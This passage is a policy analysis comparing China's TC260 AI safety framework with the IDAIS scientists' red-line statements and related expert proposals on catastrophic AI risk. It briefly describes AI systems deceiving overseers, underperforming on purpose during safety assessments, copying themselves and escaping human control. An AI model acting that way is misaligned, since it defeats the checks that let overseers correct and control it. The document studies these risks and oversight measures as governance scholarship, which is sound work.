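Matt Sheehan described a less settled position on ChinaTalk, saying that Beijing had put AI safety up for discussion but that "they haven't made up their mind" about it. He was describing the period before Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose abilities had alarmed officials in Washington. He based the remark partly on conversations in September 2025 with people involved in version 2.0, who said they were thinking about these issues but did not yet know what they thought.

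Sheehan also co-wrote the Carnegie analysis, so the two sources are not independent. They are consistent, however, because experts could put catastrophic risks into a document for domestic regulators while the leadership remained undecided about what to do.

Sheehan added that people in China had been more sceptical than Americans about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. One possible reason, which Sheehan called "half-baked", is that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official for China policy, disagreed, arguing that the Party constantly plans for the worst case and that its lack of concern came from assumptions about how much AI adds to what people can already do. Version 2.0 names terrorists, and a Chinese vice foreign minister warned the UN Security Council about terrorist misuse of AI the same month, which counts against Sheehan's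 theory. Gewirtz's explanation fits better with the framework's vagueness about how much AI would help a weapon-maker.

China's top leadership has since used stronger language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University, describes the speech as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi also distinguished between inherent and derivative risks, which are two of the framework's three classes. So either the top leadership had adopted the framework's vocabulary, or the same advisers supplied the terms for both the framework and the speech.

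DigiChina doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment as safety researchers use the word. A leader who wants AI under human control may have political control or cybersecurity in mind. A November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, is harder to read that way, because it warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

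CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Version 3.0 fits this description well, since it describes promoting AI innovation as the "first priority" and then calls for safeguards.

The stronger language also makes it harder to tell whom the framework is for. Its principles in version 3.0 promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed. Version 3.0 also appeared shortly before talks between China and the United States, but TC260 releases the framework at Cybersecurity Week every September, so the timing is weak evidence of a foreign audience. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow in overseeing AI products. Sheehan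 and Singer's view that the framework is mainly for domestic use still looks right, although by 2026 it was probably more useful to Chinese diplomats than before.

Binding rules have changed much less than the language. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the article created no new duties for developers. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions that bans virtual partners for minors. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that Chinese companies test for the most serious risks far less than American ones do, partly because they already have so many other rules to follow.

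Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council, China's cabinet, explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. This would be much stronger than anything in TC260's guidance. Zhou wants it to follow a comprehensive AI law, which China does not yet have. Two articles in state media argued against such a law in April 2026, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". In August, however, a senior Chinese diplomat told a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

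## Comparison with the IDAIS statements and other expert documents

Chinese and foreign scientists have jointly asked governments for much stronger measures than TC260 proposes. Their statements came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, and Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

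The share of signatories from Chinese institutions has grown. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, lists 19 signatories for Ditchley Park, four of them from Chinese institutions. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 for Shanghai in July 2025, about half of them from Chinese institutions. The statements therefore reflect Chinese as well as foreign views of AI risk.

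The statements don't bind governments or the signatories' employers. For example, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, both of CAICT, signed the Shanghai statement, which warned that future AI systems may escape human control. Four months later, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority.

### What the scientists asked for

The scientists at Ditchley Park warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that later systems might escape human control. They wanted governments to require registration of any model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also called for red lines, limits that no AI system may cross. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and all its copies immediately.

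Shutting down every copy would go further than version 2.0's circuit breakers. But the signatories did not explain how to find every copy of an open-weight model. They only asked governments to cooperate on building the capacity to do so.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, proposes five red lines: self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met global standards.

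The red lines on self-replication, cyberattacks and deception are strict because they concern what a system can do. A model that can copy itself without human approval and help crosses the self-replication line even if it never does so. Judging by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's self-replication tests, some models may have crossed that line by 2025. The lines on power-seeking and weapons depend on the words "unduly" and "substantially", which a regulator would have to define.

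At the Venice meeting in September 2024, participants worked out how governments might enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) adds early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

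The signatories also wanted states to be able to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Possible methods include independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. For emergencies, they proposed an international body that would make sure states adopted model registration, disclosure and "tripwires".

The Venice proposals state that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist, but they also call for developers to prove with high confidence that such systems are safe. They do not resolve this conflict. If nobody can produce the proof, a government that enforced the rule would in effect halt development above the threshold. Some signatories might welcome that, but a government that puts AI innovation first probably would not.

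At the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned their attention to deception by AI systems. They wrote that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) contrasts this with earlier statements, which described the risks as mostly in the future. The signatories called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so its newsletter's account of the meeting's importance is not independent.

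The London meeting, in April 2026, focused on misuse. Its full statement appears in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Ya-Qin Zhang founded. The signatories predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. Reaching a threshold would trigger testing and delay the model's release. They wanted the thresholds written into a legal compact so that compliance would not depend on voluntary promises alone.

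They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They reported that in two years the best AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. By mid-2025 AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. This evidence partly supports the weakest part of version 2.0's argument, the step from knowledge to a weapon, but help with some steps may not be enough to complete a weapon.

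### Where the framework differs

The table compares the main points. The red lines in its first five rows come from the Beijing statement.

| | IDAIS statements | Framework 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help | AI might one day copy itself or make a sudden leap in intelligence |
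| Power-seeking | No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly | AI might acquire resources, seek power and compete with humanity for control |
| Weapons | No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Terrorists might gain weapons knowledge, so developers should keep sensitive data out of training |
| Cyberattack | No system should be able to carry out seriously harmful attacks by itself | Unclear whether cyber weapons still count among the gravest risks |
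| Deception of overseers | No system should be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other red lines | Absent from published summaries |
| Evidence | Case studies of deception (Shanghai), test results on biology (London) | An account of how models absorb weapons knowledge, but only "cannot be excluded" for loss of control |
| Who must act | Governments through law, and developers, who must prove safety | Developers, service providers, users and regulators, through guidance |
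| Thresholds | Red lines and early-warning thresholds | Five levels of risk, with no capability threshold in published summaries |
| Verification | Independent audits, software records and mechanisms on chips | A recommended safety assessment system |
| International duties | Incident reporting, contingency plans and market access tied to global standards | More consensus and cooperation |

TC260's Framework 2.0 and the IDAIS-Beijing statement describe much of the same behaviour but draw different conclusions from it. Framework 2.0 describes a future in which AI might copy itself and seek power, while the IDAIS-Beijing statement calls for a ban on building any system that could copy itself without permission. A developer who failed the statement's test would have to stop, whereas Framework 2.0 does not seem to set a test that a developer could fail.

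The framework is much broader than the IDAIS statements. Most companies will never train a model that comes near a red line, so the statements offer them little, but a hospital or bank can use TC260's advice on leaked data, faulty software and human approval.

The apparent omission of deception from Framework 2.0 is the most serious gap, because deception can defeat other safeguards. If a model performs badly on purpose during a safety assessment, the assessors may pass it. Version 3.0 partly filled this gap with a clause on deceptive models.

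In 2024, TC260 asked developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training, which the first three IDAIS statements did not mention. The scientists later recommended similar filtering for dangerous biological knowledge in London, calling it one of the few possible safeguards for open-weight models, though they did not think it would be enough in the long run. They also wanted closer monitoring of users, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, and possible delays before developers release the most capable open models. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, a problem that the delays would address but version 2.0's assessment of open models does not.

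### Documents between the two

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025, two months before version 2.0. It is voluntary, like TC260's framework, but its structure is much closer to the IDAIS proposals. According to Concordia AI, it gives developers of general-purpose models two kinds of threshold: early warning indicators, which show that a model is approaching a danger, and red lines, which mark the limit. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, had proposed a similar scheme of yellow and red lines in 2024, along with a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve in proportion to capability.

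The laboratory's framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and strategic deception. It also covers manipulation of people and collusion between AI systems, which the Beijing statement does not list. The laboratory tested 18 leading models to check whether they had reached the warning indicators or red lines. Developers can therefore act on this framework more directly than on version 2.0's appeal for human control.

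TC260 thus had a Chinese example of capability thresholds before it issued version 2.0. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the laboratory, wrote the commentary on version 2.0 that the CAC published. If TC260 left thresholds out, as the published summaries suggest, it was probably not because the drafters were unaware of the idea. They may have thought the tests too immature or wanted to avoid limits on Chinese developers.

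The second document, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang et al., December 2025), comes from the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the work, and both have signed IDAIS statements. The document proposes joint international testing of frontier models, rules for critical resources such as computing power, and a way for countries to respond together to emergencies.

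Under the experts' proposal, countries could respond to an emergency by suspending hazardous research, restricting money and technology, or halting a dangerous deployment. These measures go well beyond a circuit breaker. But the experts set no capability threshold for using them, so countries would have to agree that a danger was catastrophic while the emergency was under way. The experts cite as a model the World Health Organization's emergency committees, which can advise governments but not compel them.

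Zeng and colleagues also focus much more than IDAIS on who makes the rules. They report that 118 of the United Nations' 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. They want the UN at the centre of any new system and criticise "small cliques" that set exclusive standards. The Beijing proposal to tie market access to an international audit could look like such a standard to a poor country that had no part in writing it. However, a small group of countries with advanced AI could probably agree on technical limits faster than the whole UN.

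Their statistics show that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, but more than 60 per cent of them involved robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. A rise in ordinary failures may justify better regulation, but it provides little evidence about catastrophic risk and does not show that loss of control has become more likely.

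Chinese companies have made vaguer promises. In July 2025 CAICT and an industry alliance updated a set of voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies had signed. The companies promised to prevent risks in "frontier fields", but the commitments do not define those risks.

### Did the scientists influence the framework?

The Beijing statement could have influenced the framework, since the scientists agreed it in March 2024, six months before version 1.0, and presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a post by FAR.AI. But FAR.AI helped to organise the first dialogue, so it has a reason to report success, and officials can express enthusiasm at a meeting without committing to anything.

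The later dates are weaker evidence that IDAIS influenced the framework. The Venice statement came out on 8 September 2024, one day before version 1.0, so it could not have shaped that text. The Shanghai meeting ended seven weeks before version 2.0, and its participants also met Chinese officials, but the published summaries of version 2.0 do not mention deception, the meeting's main subject. TC260 covered deception a year later, after new incidents had given the drafters other reasons to do so.

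The order in which documents appeared is, by itself, weak evidence that one influenced another. TC260 recommended filtering weapons data about a year and a half before the London signatories recommended something similar, but few people would conclude that TC260 had persuaded them.

The wording matches most closely on registration. The Beijing signatories wanted countries to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Version 1.0 proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had reached a threshold. TC260 may have borrowed the idea, or it may have extended an existing practice, since Chinese developers already had to file models with the CAC.

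The lists of dangerous behaviour match less closely. The Beijing statement and version 1.0 both include self-replication and power-seeking, but version 1.0 adds self-awareness and omits deception. A drafter working directly from the Beijing statement would have had little reason to replace deception with self-awareness.

Documents can also use the same phrase with different meanings. DigiChina points to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech in July 2026, that seems to define human control more broadly than alignment researchers do. Its definition includes preserving human judgement and power in a society that uses AI. An official could support human control in this sense without worrying that a model might resist shutdown.

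The official wording probably influenced the experts in at least one case. Zeng and colleagues cite version 2.0 and write of "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development", almost the same words as the new principle TC260 had published three months earlier. They also repeat the framework's list of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and its call to trace the end use of AI. They were writing for a forum organised by the CAC, so they had good reason to use its vocabulary.

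The contributors that TC260 acknowledges include leading laboratories and universities, and many IDAIS signatories work at such places. Some overlap was likely because China has only a few leading AI institutions, and it is better evidence that signatories had access to TC260 than that they influenced the framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the strongest connection, since it helped host the 2025 dialogue and its director now leads TC260's working group on AI safety standards. That gives people close to IDAIS a way to shape future standards, but it does not show who wrote the catastrophic-risk clauses in version 2.0.

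The main alternative explanation is that TC260 and the scientists drew on the same international debate. In October 2023, the month of the Ditchley Park meeting, China issued the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to become more controllable and for countries to stop terrorists and extremist groups from misusing it. The introduction to version 1.0 describes the framework as a way to implement this initiative (SESEC, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). TC260 therefore had an official Chinese source for two of its main concerns before the Beijing statement.

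China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where a Chinese vice minister called for AI to remain under human control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Science* of an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI. Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua, co-wrote the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. A year later, four months before version 2.0, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a separate research area.

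Chinese officials also had advisers outside IDAIS. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, Zheng publicly warned that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond human control. The warning resembles version 3.0's passage on recursive self-improvement more closely than anything in the Beijing red lines does, but the resemblance does not prove that the warning was the source.

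The two explanations overlap because some people took part in both the international debate and Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and describes how leading figures later joined international meetings while building institutions in China. These scientists probably helped to make catastrophic risk a respectable subject in Chinese policy. It is much less certain that an IDAIS statement led to any particular clause in the framework. Earlier drafts or accounts from the drafters could settle this, especially if they showed where TC260 got its list of dangerous behaviours.
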